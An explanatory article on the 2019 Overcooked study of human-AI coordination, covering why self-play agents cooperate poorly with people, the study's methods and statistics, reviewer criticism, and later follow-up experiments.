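# The 2019 Overcooked study of human-AI coordination

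## Why an agent that plays well with itself may play badly with people

The 2019 Overcooked study tested whether an AI agent that has practised a cooperative task only with copies of itself can do that task well with a person. It used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which players run a kitchen together. Agents that had practised this way scored highly with their copies, but with people they scored lower overall than an agent that had practised with a simple model of human play.

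Carroll, Shah and colleagues published the study as *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Five of the seven authors worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and the other two, Mark Ho and Tom Griffiths, at Princeton. Micah Carroll was then an intern and Rohin Shah a PhD student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah and Micah Carroll Publish "Collaborating with Humans Requires Understanding Them"* (2019).

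### Self-play

Self-play means training an agent by having it play with copies of itself. The agent's policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, starts out close to random. The agent plays many games, and after each batch a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards the actions that led to higher scores. Since the other player is a copy, it improves at the same pace, and nobody has to collect records of human play. In a variation called population-based training, several agents train with one another, and the algorithm periodically replaces the worst with an altered copy of the best. Carroll and colleagues tested agents of both kinds.

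By 2019, self-play had produced some of the best-known results in AI. AlphaZero had used it to reach superhuman play in chess and Go (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). On 13 April 2019, after ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). DeepMind's AlphaStar did well at StarCraft II with a close relative of self-play, though it also learned by imitating human players. Shah recalled on the podcast TalkRL that he and his co-authors wrote their paper after these results had suggested self-play "was going to be a really big thing".

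However, all of these games are contests. Dota also requires five team-mates to work together, but OpenAI Five's team-mates had trained together. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, add that the team-mates shared all their information, which makes the game equivalent to one between two players. OpenAI also put people and agents on the same Dota team, and presented this as a compelling vision for how humans and AI might interact. One of the human players, Sheever, said it "felt nice" when an AI team-mate gave his life for her, but this doesn't show how much better or worse her team would have done with another kind of partner.

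### What a human mistake does in each kind of game

Carroll and colleagues explain their reasoning with two small game trees. In both, the agent chooses a branch, and then the human chooses where the game ends. The agent plans assuming the human will choose perfectly.

One game tree shows a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The agent takes a branch that would give it 3 points against a perfect opponent. The human makes a mistake, so the agent gets 7 points instead of the expected 3.

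The other tree is a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same reward. The agent takes a branch that is worth 8 if the human does the right thing, but the human makes a mistake and both receive 1.

If the human errs with probability *p*, the agent's branch in the zero-sum game is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 7*p*, or 3 + 4*p*, which is never less than the 3 it had planned for. In the common-payoff game, the branch is worth 8(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 8 − 7*p*, which is 4.5 with a partner who errs half the time. If another branch gave both players 5 whatever that partner did, the agent should take it, but an agent that assumes a perfect partner would always choose the branch that could give 8.

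The same contrast holds in games of any size, and the reason is short enough to give in full. Write *u*(π, σ) for the agent's expected score when it follows policy π and the other player follows policy σ. If self-play settles down at all, it settles on an equilibrium, a pair of policies π\* and σ\* such that neither player can do better by changing policy alone. In a zero-sum game the opponent does best by making the agent's score as low as possible, so σ\* is already the worst thing that can happen to π\*, and for every other opponent

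*u*(π\*, σ) ≥ *u*(π\*, σ\*).

In a common-payoff game the partner does best by making the shared score as high as possible. So σ\* is the best thing that can happen to π\*, and the inequality turns round:

*u*(π\*, σ) ≤ *u*(π\*, σ\*).

An agent's score with its own copy is therefore the lowest it can get against any opponent in a zero-sum game, but the highest it can get with any partner in a cooperative one. Game theorists call the agent's policy in the zero-sum case a minimax policy because it makes the worst possible outcome as good as it can be. By the minimax theorem, such a policy exists in every finite two-player zero-sum game and guarantees the agent a certain minimum score against any opponent. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) says this property makes such games unusually easy to analyse, but warns that zero-sum games are rare outside the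 laboratory.

Even in two-player zero-sum games, the guarantee holds only for a policy that has fully converged, and a neural network playing Go only approximates one. More computing power does bring an agent closer to the guarantee in these games. Outside them, self-play may cycle between strategies without settling, and no such guarantee exists for games that involve cooperation. Bakhtin and colleagues write that self-play alone cannot ensure good results with humans in cooperative games, even with infinite computing power and memory.

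Shah gave a more mechanical account on TalkRL. When an agent competes with its copy, the copy can exploit any flaw in its strategy, so training finds and corrects the flaw. Over time this drives the agent through a wide range of strategies and makes it hard to exploit. When the agent cooperates with its copy, a habit that would ruin a game with somebody else does no harm. The pair already gets the maximum reward, so the learning algorithm doesn't correct the habit.

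Training the agent with a hostile partner would restore the pressure, but it fails in Overcooked because, as Shah pointed out in the same interview, the partner can stand in front of the serving station for the whole game. The agent can then cook soup but never deliver it, so the best score it can guarantee is zero. A minimax policy exists, but it is useless. Any workable method has to assume something about the partner, and the dispute is over which assumptions to make.

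### Partners who are different without being wrong

In the game trees the human makes a mistake, but a partner who plays well in a different way can cause the same loss. Many joint tasks have several equally good solutions, each of which works only if both partners follow it. Such a solution is called a convention, such as driving on the left. Lerer and Peysakhovich made this case against self-play a year before the Overcooked paper, in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018). They noted that self-driving cars that train together in a simulator may learn never to crash into each other and still drive on the wrong side of the road for the society they will enter. In a cooking game, the convention may be as small as which side a partner brings the onions from, an example in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023).

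When the Overcooked paper came out, Shah described the problem differently in his Alignment Forum post *Human-AI Collaboration*. He wrote that humans cause a distributional shift for a self-play agent, meaning that the situations it meets in use differ from those it trained on. A person walks to places where the agent's training partner, a copy of itself, never went, and the agent has no practice responding. Both descriptions often fit the same collision in a corridor, but they suggest different remedies. Shah's suggests giving the agent wider experience, while the other suggests giving it knowledge of what people actually do.

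Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, offers a fairly clean comparison between zero-sum play and play that requires cooperation. Bakhtin and colleagues describe an earlier agent, DORA, that learned the game by self-play without human data. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version, which is zero-sum. In the full seven-player game, where players need one another's support, it did well among copies of itself but played poorly with anyone else. The full game mixes cooperation with competition and has more players, so the comparison doesn't isolate cooperation perfectly, but DORA's two-player success makes it hard to blame a weak learning algorithm.

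In 2019, it would still take an experiment to find out how much worse such an agent does with real people. Lerer and Peysakhovich had tested their idea with artificial agents standing in for the existing group. People are less predictable than those agents, but they also adapt, so a human partner might work out the agent's habits and make up much of the loss.

### The kitchen

Carroll and colleagues built a version of Overcooked with the same premise but without most of the recipes. Two players share a kitchen on a small grid. To make a soup, they put three onions into a pot, which then cooks for 20 timesteps. One of them must then fill a dish with the soup and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery gives both players 20 points, so this is a common-payoff game. At every timestep, each player takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or interact with whatever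 is in front of them (to pick things up, put them down or serve them).

These steps are not hard individually, but they are hard to do quickly next to someone else, because two players cannot occupy the same square and every detour or stand-off delays the soup. Pairs have to settle who does what and who goes where. The researchers designed five kitchen layouts, each testing a somewhat different part of this coordination.

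- **Cramped Room** is a single small space in which the players get in each other's way very easily. Its demands are mostly about movement: stepping aside, and not standing in front of the thing a partner needs.
- **Asymmetric Advantages** gives each player a separate area with its own onions, dishes and serving counter, and places two pots between them. One player has a short walk to serve and a long one for onions, and the other has the reverse. Each could make soups alone, but the pair scores more if both do the jobs that their side makes quick.
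- **Coordination Ring** is a narrow loop around a central counter, with onions in one corner and pots in the opposite one. If one player goes clockwise and the other anticlockwise, they meet head-on and somebody has to back up.
- **Forced Coordination** puts a counter between the players. One side has the onions and dishes, the other the pots and the serving counter. Collisions are impossible, but neither player can complete a soup alone, and everything depends on passing the right object at the right time.
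- **Counter Circuit** is a longer loop, and players can carry onions all the way round it. The faster method, which is easy to miss, is for one player to pass onions across the middle counter to the other.

Coordination Ring is the clearest example of why an agent's good score with a copy of itself is weak evidence that it will play well with people. Going clockwise is no better than going anticlockwise, so training can settle on either, and two copies that share the habit will never collide. A person joining the game has no way of knowing which direction the agent has learned.

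### Why Shah thought the work mattered for alignment

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers intend. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Shah linked the cooking game to alignment mainly through the assistance game, a framework in which a human and an agent work towards a shared objective that only the human knows. In an assistance game, also known by the older name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the agent has to learn what the human wants from what they say and do, while also helping them. One of Shah's examples on TalkRL was a household robot that sees someone collecting the ingredients for a pie and gets out the mixing bowl.

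That robot must guess that the person wants a pie, which is preference learning, and then fit its movements and timing to theirs, which is coordination. Shah called assistance games "extremely intractable" because an ideal agent would keep a probability for every goal the human might have and update all of them after each human action. He proposed working on the two problems separately. Most researchers in the area had worked on preference learning, usually with coordination removed. The Overcooked study instead removes preference learning by giving the agent the true reward, so an agent that fails does so despite having the same goal as its human partner.

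The description of assistance games as "intractable" is now somewhat dated. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes earlier assistance games as small grid worlds with about ten or fewer possible reward settings and goals such as collecting lemons. Its own environment has about 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, which the method handles with large-scale game-solving techniques. This weakens the practical reason for splitting the problem in two, but an assistant still has to coordinate well.

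Shah described his reasons as "rationalizations of the research after the fact". He thought assistance games were reasonably likely to be useful but would not solve everything. For instance, they might not ensure that a trained system adopts the goal its designers trained it on. He also thought it was worth learning how an AI system should coordinate with an agent unlike itself, regardless of assistance games, but he called this a broad intuition and said he had no concrete story to back it.

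Shah expected the main benefit to come from other researchers. He reasoned that if people who build useful AI systems tend to fix the problems they run into, it helps for them to run into those problems sooner. He and Carroll had spent a good deal of time cleaning up the code so that others could use it, though he added that he would not be too surprised if they used it for something else. The environment is now a public software package, HumanCompatibleAI's *Overcooked-AI*, which its makers describe as a benchmark for cooperation between humans and AI. The citation database Scopus has counted 314 citations of the 2019 paper, but that doesn't show whether anyone found a safety problem earlier than they otherwise would have. A more direct sign of the study's influence is that *AssistanceZero* cites it among the work on modelling human behaviour that it builds on, so the study did eventually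 contribute to research on assistance games, which Shah had given as its first justification.

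## How the 2019 experiment was done and what it found

An agent that learns by reinforcement needs millions of timesteps of practice, but a game of Overcooked between two people produced about 1,200. Carroll and colleagues therefore recorded a small number of games between people, trained neural networks to imitate the players, and had the human-aware agent practise with one of these networks. They also ran most of their tests with the networks and brought in real people only at the end.

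### Two models of human play

The players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers discarded games that ended early and games with very low scores, roughly those that one person could have matched alone. The cut-off was 220 points, or 11 soups, in Cramped Room and 160 points in Forced Coordination, where a lone player cannot score at all. This left 17 games for Asymmetric Advantages, 16 each for Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, 15 for Counter Circuit and 12 for Forced Coordination. The models therefore imitate fairly competent pairs, because the data exclude the weakest players, who might have given an agent the most trouble.

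The researchers randomly split each layout's games into two halves. They used one half to train the behaviour-cloned model that the human-aware agent would practise with, and the other to train the proxy human, which took the place of a person in the tests. Without the split, an agent could have scored well by exploiting the quirks of the model it had trained with. The split left only six to nine games for training each model, although every game supplied the moves of two players.

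Behaviour cloning treats imitation as a classification problem. The network receives a description of the situation and gives a probability for each of the six actions, and training raises the probability of the action that the person took. Because there were so few games to learn from, the researchers described each situation to the network with 64 hand-designed numbers, such as the relative positions of the other player, the nearest onion and the nearest pot in each state of readiness. The reinforcement-learning agents received the complete map instead.

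The models sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a model take a random action once it had stayed in the same position for three timesteps. As far as they could tell, this didn't change its behaviour much in other ways.

The researchers trained five versions of each model and chose one of each by hand, looking for a proxy human that scored slightly higher than the training model. They reasoned that an imitation usually plays a little worse than the person it imitates, so the training model should play a little worse than the proxy human. When paired with themselves, most models scored about as well as an average person on Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. They did significantly worse on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so the simulated results for those two layouts are weaker evidence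 about people.

### Training the human-aware agent

The human-aware agent trains in a kitchen where the human model is part of the environment, like the pots and counters. Suppose the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. The human model takes action *b* with probability π<sub>H</sub>(*b* | *s*), and the rules of the game, *T*, then determine the next situation *s*′. For the agent, the two steps merge into one:

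*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*b*</sub> π<sub>H</sub>(*b* | *s*) *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*).

Since the human model never changes, this is an ordinary single-player problem. The researchers solved it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps each update to the policy small. They used the same algorithm for self-play.

A conference reviewer of Carroll and colleagues' paper pointed out that training with the wrong partner is like training with the wrong transition rule, *P* in the equation above. In theory, then, an agent trained with an accurate human model should beat a self-play agent. But it was unclear whether a crude model, learned from a handful of games, would be accurate enough to help.

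Training with the human model from the start didn't work on most layouts. A competent human model can make soup by itself, so a beginner agent collects points while doing almost nothing. The agents settled into this and never learned to play well. On four layouts, the researchers therefore started the human-aware agent with pure self-play and gradually shifted its training to the human model. In Cramped Room, for example, the agent played only with itself for 500,000 timesteps. The share of self-play then fell steadily to zero at 3 million, after which the agent trained only with the human model. The fifth layout, Forced Coordination, didn't need to start with self-play because neither player earns anything there until both do their part.

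### The comparison agents

The self-play agent is the simplest comparison. For population-based training, the researchers used only three agents. They trained every pairing, holding one partner fixed while the other learned. They made each altered copy by slightly changing training settings such as the learning rate.

The researchers thought population-based training might help agents cope better with people, because each agent had to play with several partners. But the population had three agents with the same network design, learning the same game from the same rewards, so the partners probably varied little. A poor result for this population is weak evidence against populations in general, and later researchers tried much larger ones.

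A third comparison used pure imitation, with the behaviour-cloned model itself taking the agent's place. A reviewer thought this baseline was inappropriate because the agent's job is to collaborate with a person, not to act like one. The comparison is still useful because if the imitation agent had done as well as the human-aware agent, reinforcement learning on top of the human model would have been unnecessary.

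The researchers also tested planners, which search for a good course of action instead of learning one from practice. The coupled planner works out a near-optimal plan for both players, carries out its own first action, observes what its partner did, and plans again from there. It assumes that the partner will follow the best plan from then on, no matter how often the partner has failed to do so. A human-aware planner instead uses a model of the partner to predict each of the partner's actions and plans around them. Planning took so much computation that the researchers could run the planners on only two layouts.

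### Results with the proxy human

In simulation, each agent played 400-timestep games with the proxy human, and its score was the total reward. For the reinforcement-learning agents, Carroll and colleagues averaged the scores over 100 games and repeated the training with five random seeds to check that a result didn't depend on one lucky run.

The agents from self-play and population-based training did very well when paired with agents like themselves, but struggled to match even the imitation agent when paired with the proxy human. The human-aware agent did better with the proxy human than any of these agents.

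A drop in score with a human partner is not in itself a failure of coordination, because a slow partner lowers the score of any team. To separate the two causes, the researchers trained another agent with the proxy human itself and called its score the "gold standard". This agent had practised with exactly the partner it would meet in the test. Let *A* be the self-play agent's score with its copy, *B* its score with the proxy human, and *G* the gold standard. Then

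*A* − *B* = (*A* − *G*) + (*G* − *B*).

*A* − *G* is roughly the loss from having a less capable partner. *G* − *B* is a loss that a better-prepared agent avoided with the same partner, so human error cannot account for it. Both were positive overall, and the second was large, since the gold standard scored far above the imitation agent, which the self-play agent struggled to match. If anything, the avoidable loss is larger than *G* − *B*, because the learning algorithm that produced the gold standard may have missed better ways to play with the proxy.

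The human-aware agent also fell short of the gold standard. The researchers attribute this remaining gap to differences between the model it trained with and the proxy human.

Self-play did not always find the best joint strategy. In one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, a self-play agent paired with the proxy human scored higher than a pair of self-play agents. The researchers suggest that the proxy human's role in that pairing is hard to learn by reinforcement.

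The simulation is a favourable test for the human-aware agent. Its training partner and test partner learned from different games, but those games came from the same pool of players, and both models used the same hand-designed features and kind of network. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the training model is very probably closer to the proxy human than to a real person. The simulated result shows that knowing roughly how a partner behaves can help an agent a lot, but it doesn't show how much of that gain would remain with real people.

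### Why the planner got stuck

The coupled planner scored higher when paired with a copy of itself than the self-play agent did with its own copy, as expected from a near-optimal method. With the proxy human, it scored far below the gold standard. Much of the loss seemed to come from timing, because the planner assumed its partner would move optimally and the proxy human was much slower.

The human-aware planner did better than the coupled planner when the researchers gave it the exact proxy human as its model. When they gave it the other behaviour-cloned model, trained on the other half of the games, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing.

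The loops arose because the researchers made the human models deterministic, so that each always took its most probable action. They did this because planning around a partner who acts at random means considering every action the partner might take at every step, which required too much computation. Suppose the planner's model predicts that the partner will step aside, but the proxy human's most probable action is to stay put. The planner tries to walk through, fails, and ends up in the same situation as before. It then makes the same prediction and the same plan, the proxy human makes the same choice, and this can repeat for the rest of the game even if the two models differ only slightly.

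The reinforcement-learning agents did not face this problem, because their partners chose actions at random according to the model's probabilities. The planner's failure therefore mostly shows the risk of deterministic planning with an inexact model. It also limits the planning experiment's support for human models to cases where the planner has an exact model of its partner. The researchers state this condition in their abstract, but it could not be met with a real person. The planning scores are also rougher, because the planners played for 100 timesteps and the researchers multiplied the result by four.

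### The user study

The researchers recruited 60 people aged 20 to 59 on Mechanical Turk to play with the agents. Each participant played all five layouts with one type of agent: self-play, population-based or human-aware. The researchers did not include the imitation agent or the planners in this test.

The human-aware agent scored higher than both of the others on three layouts and about as well as the better of them on the remaining two. An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, gave *F*(2,224) = 6.49, *p* < .01 for the overall difference. In follow-up comparisons, the human-aware agent outscored the self-play agent (*p* = .01) and the population-based agent (*p* < .01). A *p* of .01 means that if the two agents were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear in about one in a hundred studies.

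In some cases people also scored significantly higher with the human-aware agent than pairs of people had scored together. An imitation can rarely outperform the players it learned from, so the researchers infer that the human-aware agent would also have beaten pure imitation in those cases. The comparison disadvantages the human pairs because their scores come from the first 400 timesteps of much longer games, so they had no reason to rush to deliver a last soup before the cutoff. The researchers expect this effect to be small.

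Carroll and colleagues attributed the differences between layouts to how well each part of their method had worked. In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one starting position of Asymmetric Advantages, the human model was good and the reinforcement learning succeeded, and the human-aware agent did best there. In the other starting position of Asymmetric Advantages, the agent had learned to leave most of the hard work to its partner, a problem the gradual shift from self-play was meant to prevent. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the human model was poor, so the agent had practised with a partner that behaved quite unlike a person. Their explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results.

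The researchers also checked how well each policy predicted what the participants did. The self-play and population-based policies predicted poorly, and the behaviour-cloned models did much better. The self-play policies sometimes gave almost no probability to the action a person took. To keep the calculation from breaking down, the researchers counted any probability below one in a thousand as one in a thousand, which made the self-play and population-based policies look better than they were. Since a self-play agent has only trained with partners who act as it does, its policy is in effect its model of other people, and this test shows that the model was inaccurate.

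### Why the advantage shrank with people

The human-aware agent's advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy human. The researchers guessed that the participants adapted to their agents. The proxy human cannot adapt, since it responds to a given situation the same way throughout a game. Adaptation should help the self-play agent most, because its habits are the strangest, so a partner gains the most by learning them. The guess fits the results, but the researchers didn't test it separately, for example by checking whether the gap between agents narrowed during a game.

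There are at least two other possible reasons. The behaviour-cloned model predicts real people less well than it predicts the proxy human, so the human-aware agent was less prepared to play with them. The two experiments also used different agents. After seeing the results of the user study, the researchers improved the training settings and updated the simulations but did not rerun the user study, so some of the difference between simulation and reality may come from comparing newer agents with older ones.

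The original code, HumanCompatibleAI's *Human-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, includes scripts that reproduce the reinforcement-learning results, and its maintainers now keep it only for that purpose. But repeating the test with people would require new participants.

### The games left out

The researchers removed 41 games from the user study after inspecting the recordings: 15 with the population-based agent, 11 with the self-play agent and 15 with the human-aware agent. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, the person seemed uninterested in cooking and mainly watched the agent or got in its way. The participants knew that their partner was an AI, and the researchers suspected that these people were trying to find situations where it would fail.

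It is reasonable to leave out people who were not attempting the task, but the researchers decided to do so after collecting the data, and labelling someone "non-cooperative" takes judgement, unlike checking whether a score is below 220. Whether a person cooperates may also depend on the agent, since someone whose partner keeps blocking the corridor might give up and start blocking back. This is somewhat less of a concern because the self-play agent had the fewest games excluded.

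With the uncooperative games put back in, the human-aware agent's advantage over the population-based agent was still significant (*p* < .01), but its advantage over the self-play agent narrowly missed the usual .05 threshold (*p* = .06). The average scores stayed much the same, so the human-aware agent still came out ahead. The scores varied more, as expected when some people were not really playing. The comparison with self-play, which is central to the paper, was close enough to the threshold that its significance depended on which games were counted.

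Another reason the *p*-values may be somewhat too small is that the analysis appears to have counted each game separately. The 224 in *F*(2,224) reflects the number of observations and is far larger than the number of participants, which was 60. One person's five games are not independent evidence, because someone who is quick with the keyboard will be quick in every kitchen. An analysis that allowed for this would probably have given a less certain result.

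### What the reviewers asked for

NeurIPS published the reviews of Carroll and colleagues' paper. One reviewer gave it "really high marks" for testing a widespread assumption about self-play. Another liked the paper but wanted larger user studies in more diverse environments, partly to learn which tasks call for a human model. Human data can be hard to obtain, so it would help to know beforehand when it isn't worth collecting. The same reviewer noticed that the error bars in the submitted draft were clearly separated on only two layouts, and asked whether the statistical test distinguished between layouts. The published analysis adjusts for layout but reports one overall effect, so it supports a claim about the average across the five layouts, not about each one.

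A third reviewer questioned the paper's novelty. Researchers in human-robot interaction had long built robots that did not assume an optimal human, as the paper says. This reviewer also asked whether the fixed order of the layouts let participants improve with practice. The user study kept that order, which makes the layouts hard to compare, since participants had more practice by the time they reached the later ones. The fixed order does not favour any one agent, because all three groups played the layouts in the same order.

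In their reply, the researchers argued that the earlier work had mostly used planning and that the point still had to be made for deep reinforcement learning, where self-play had become standard. The third reviewer found this reasonable, and according to the summary review of Carroll and colleagues' paper, all the reviewers were content with the response. The request for more varied environments went largely unmet, as the published study still has five small kitchens and a separate agent for each.

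The researchers ran one extra experiment for their reply, comparing their method with an older assumption from robotics that people act optimally apart from some random noise. This comparison is relevant to a concern they raise in the published paper that the human-aware agent may have benefited from practising with an erratic partner, whether or not that partner resembled a person.

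## What caused the failure: unfamiliar situations or clashing conventions

Carroll and colleagues watched their agents play and noticed several habits that seemed to reduce the number of soups the team delivered. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, while people used both. An agent would wait for its partner to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-based agents usually accounted for movement in only one direction during each part of the task. People had no fixed direction, and when the two players met head-on, they kept colliding until the person gave way.

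In Cramped Room, these agents always carried a finished soup to the serving counter by stepping right and then down, even when a person stood in the top right corner and stepping down first would have avoided that person. People noticed this during the game and learned to stay out of the corner.

The human-aware agent was more flexible. It used both pots. On the ring, it tended to adapt its route to the person's when carrying onions, but it kept to the shortest path when taking a plate to a finished soup. The researchers offer these observations as speculation and do not report how often each behavior occurred.

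### Two explanations for the same collision

Clashing conventions seem to explain the trouble in the ring layout better than unfamiliar situations do. Suppose each training run is equally likely to settle on moving clockwise or anticlockwise. A pair with the same habit scores *S*, and a pair with opposite habits scores *M*. Two agents from separate runs then average (*S* + *M*)/2, which is (*S* − *M*)/2 less than each scores with its copy. This loss shrinks only if the agents learn to notice the clash and give way, which raises *M*, or if something pushes every run towards the same direction.

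*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of failure, which occurred in Cramped Room games with the agents that the 2019 team had put online. When a person left plates on several counters, the agents stood still in corners or kept picking up an onion and putting it down again. The players did not disagree about how to make soup, and every step was still possible. But efficient agents rarely leave plates lying about, so they get little practice in such a kitchen. The human-aware agent had the same weakness.

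Gessler and colleagues use a guessing game to show that unfamiliar situations and clashing conventions can lead to identical scores. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two light bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights up for a cat and an odd-numbered one that lights up for a dog. The other player, Bob, sees which bulb is lit and guesses the animal. Bob can always guess correctly by checking whether the bulb's number is odd or even, so the players don't need to agree on a convention beforehand.

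The researchers trained ten pairs by self-play and then swapped the partners. The new pairs did badly because each Bob had learned only which bulbs went with his own Alice's favourite button. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner. The swapped pairs' scores alone might have suggested instead that each pair had invented a private code.

The agent's habit of using only one pot in Asymmetric Advantages fits either explanation. The agent may have settled on a convention about which pot to use, or it may never have practised with a soup in the bottom pot.

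### The doubt that the 2019 authors raised

If unfamiliar situations caused most of the loss, the human-aware agent may have done better mainly because its training partner was erratic, a possibility Carroll and colleagues raised. A behaviour-cloned model acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so it leads its partner into more varied situations.

The researchers thought it unlikely that unfamiliar situations caused the failure, for two reasons. Population-based training is supposed to produce more robust agents than self-play, but the agents it produced had the same trouble with people. The coupled planner also did badly with the proxy human, although it replans at every step and so no situation is unfamiliar to it.

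The population is weak evidence, since it contained only three similar agents. The planner is better evidence, because it could handle every situation and still did worse when it had the wrong expectation about its partner. However, much of the planner's loss seemed to come from timing rather than from clashing conventions or a lack of experience. The planner's results also don't show how much of a trained network's loss comes from wrong expectations, because gaps in the network's experience can also make it perform worse.

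The researchers conceded that reinforcement learning over a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost score, and they proposed training a single agent on arbitrary layouts. Such an agent would encounter far more situations, and it might also have to learn more general ways of coordinating, perhaps the ones people use. Because the experiment would address both suspected causes at once, success would show that self-play could be made to work without human data, but not which cause had been responsible for the failure.

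### Testing agents on awkward situations

Three of the 2019 authors studied unfamiliar situations with colleagues from the University of Nottingham and Microsoft Research in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021). The team first tried pairing agents with people, but human play varied so much that they would have needed huge samples to learn anything. They turned instead to unit testing, a software engineering practice in which a programmer specifies an unusual input and the output the program should give.

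Each test places the agent in a particular kitchen situation with a chosen partner, where the right action would be obvious to a person with time to think. The agent passes if it takes that action within a time limit. The researchers ran the tests 50 times, with small changes to details such as starting positions, and scored the agent by the share it passed.

Some tests depend only on the state of the kitchen. For example, when the partner is already holding a plate, the agent is best placed to fetch the next onion, whatever kind of player the partner is. Others depend on the partner's behaviour. If the partner is determined to deliver a soup and the agent is blocking the path, the agent should move. The remaining tests also require memory. In one, the partner has stopped playing, which the agent can discover only by noticing that the partner hasn't moved for a while. The agent should then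 deliver the soup itself.

The researchers trained agents with various human models on four new layouts, and none scored above 65% on the tests. A planner the researchers wrote by hand, with rules for taking its partner into account, passed 86% of the kitchen-state tests, 95% of the partner tests and 75% of the memory tests, so the tests were not unreasonably hard. Training with a human model evidently left large gaps in what the agents could handle.

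One remedy was to start each training game from a moment in a recorded game between two people, instead of from the usual starting position. This raised the test scores in nearly every comparison. But the average reward with 20 simulated partners stayed the same for agents trained with behaviour-cloned models and fell for agents trained with versions of the hand-written planner.

If these agents lost many points in ordinary games because of unfamiliar situations, varied starts should have raised their average score as well. But they had all practised with some model of a person and had probably met the common situations that way, so a self-play agent has much more to gain from varied starts. Knott and colleagues show that gaps in experience are real and that average scores can hide them, but their experiment doesn't show how much those gaps contributed to the self-play agents' losses in 2019.

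### Giving self-play agents one another's situations

Gessler and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, tested self-play agents more directly by pairing agents from separate training runs, a method called cross-play. They measured the gap between an agent's score with a copy of itself and its average score in cross-play, then asked how much of that gap would disappear if the agents had practised in the situations that cross-play produces. Their procedure has four steps.

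1. Start ten agents that differ only in their random seed, and have every possible pair play some games.
2. Save every tenth state from those games in a shared pool. A state records where the players and objects are, but not which agents were playing.
3. Train each agent by self-play, starting every game from a state drawn at random from the pool.
4. Empty the pool and repeat the process, ten times in all.

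No agent trains with another, so two agents can't develop a convention by practising together. Each agent gets as much total training as one trained by ordinary self-play. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* had already used a similar technique, called mixed-play, to keep agents acting in good faith while training them to learn different conventions.

The scores are averages over 500 games. Small mismatches in the gaps are due to rounding.

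| Layout | Ordinary self-play: with copy | Ordinary self-play: cross-play | Gap | Varied starts: with copy | Varied starts: cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

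Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the failure in cross-play comes from poor coverage of states rather than a real difficulty in coordinating. They therefore consider the original Overcooked a poor test of zero-shot coordination, or cooperating with a partner never met in training. Their conclusion fits the results well in Forced Coordination, where the gap nearly vanished. The gap shrank by somewhat more than half in Counter Circuit, but 60% of it remained in Coordination Ring.

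On the ring, the agents' cross-play score doubled, and no pair failed completely. The gap understates this improvement because the agents also got better at playing with their copies. Some agents had learned a faster method worth around 300 points, while others had not. Part of the remaining gap may therefore come from pairing agents that learned different methods, one faster than the other, rather than from a clash between equally good conventions.

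The researchers also expect few lasting clashes for a theoretical reason. Both players can see the whole kitchen, so each could work out every good joint plan from any point in the game. They fail only if they pick plans that conflict immediately, as when they meet in a corridor and neither backs up.

To check that varied starts don't close every gap, the researchers built new layouts in which players need to share information. In one layout, only one player can see which soup to make, and the other has to cook it. The informed player can press a button that reveals the recipe for a small penalty, but self-play agents learn to avoid the penalty by using private signals, such as leaving an ingredient on the middle counter. Ordinary self-play agents scored 154 with their copies and −55 in cross-play, while those trained with varied starts scored 156 and −17. Varied starts cut the gap by more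 than half on only one of the six new layouts. This makes it more plausible that the agents had mostly lacked experience in the layouts where varied starts did close a gap, such as Forced Coordination.

It is much less certain that the findings about these agents apply to people. The ten agents supplied one another's training situations and were then tested together, so each had practised in the situations that its test partners tend to create. Collecting the situations that people tend to create before testing would require recording human play. Gessler and colleagues did not test their agents with people.

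In Cramped Room, separately trained self-play agents lost almost nothing (2 points) when paired with each other, but in the 2019 user study the self-play agent still did worse with people than the human-aware agent did. The two studies used different implementations, so the comparison is rough. Ten agents that have all learned to cook efficiently will not stand idle in a corner or cover the counters with plates. The small gap shows that they play alike, but it is little evidence of how they would cope with a person who plays differently. If anything, this makes unfamiliar situations a more plausible cause of the losses with people, but it weakens the cross-play scores as evidence for that explanation.

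### One agent for many kitchens

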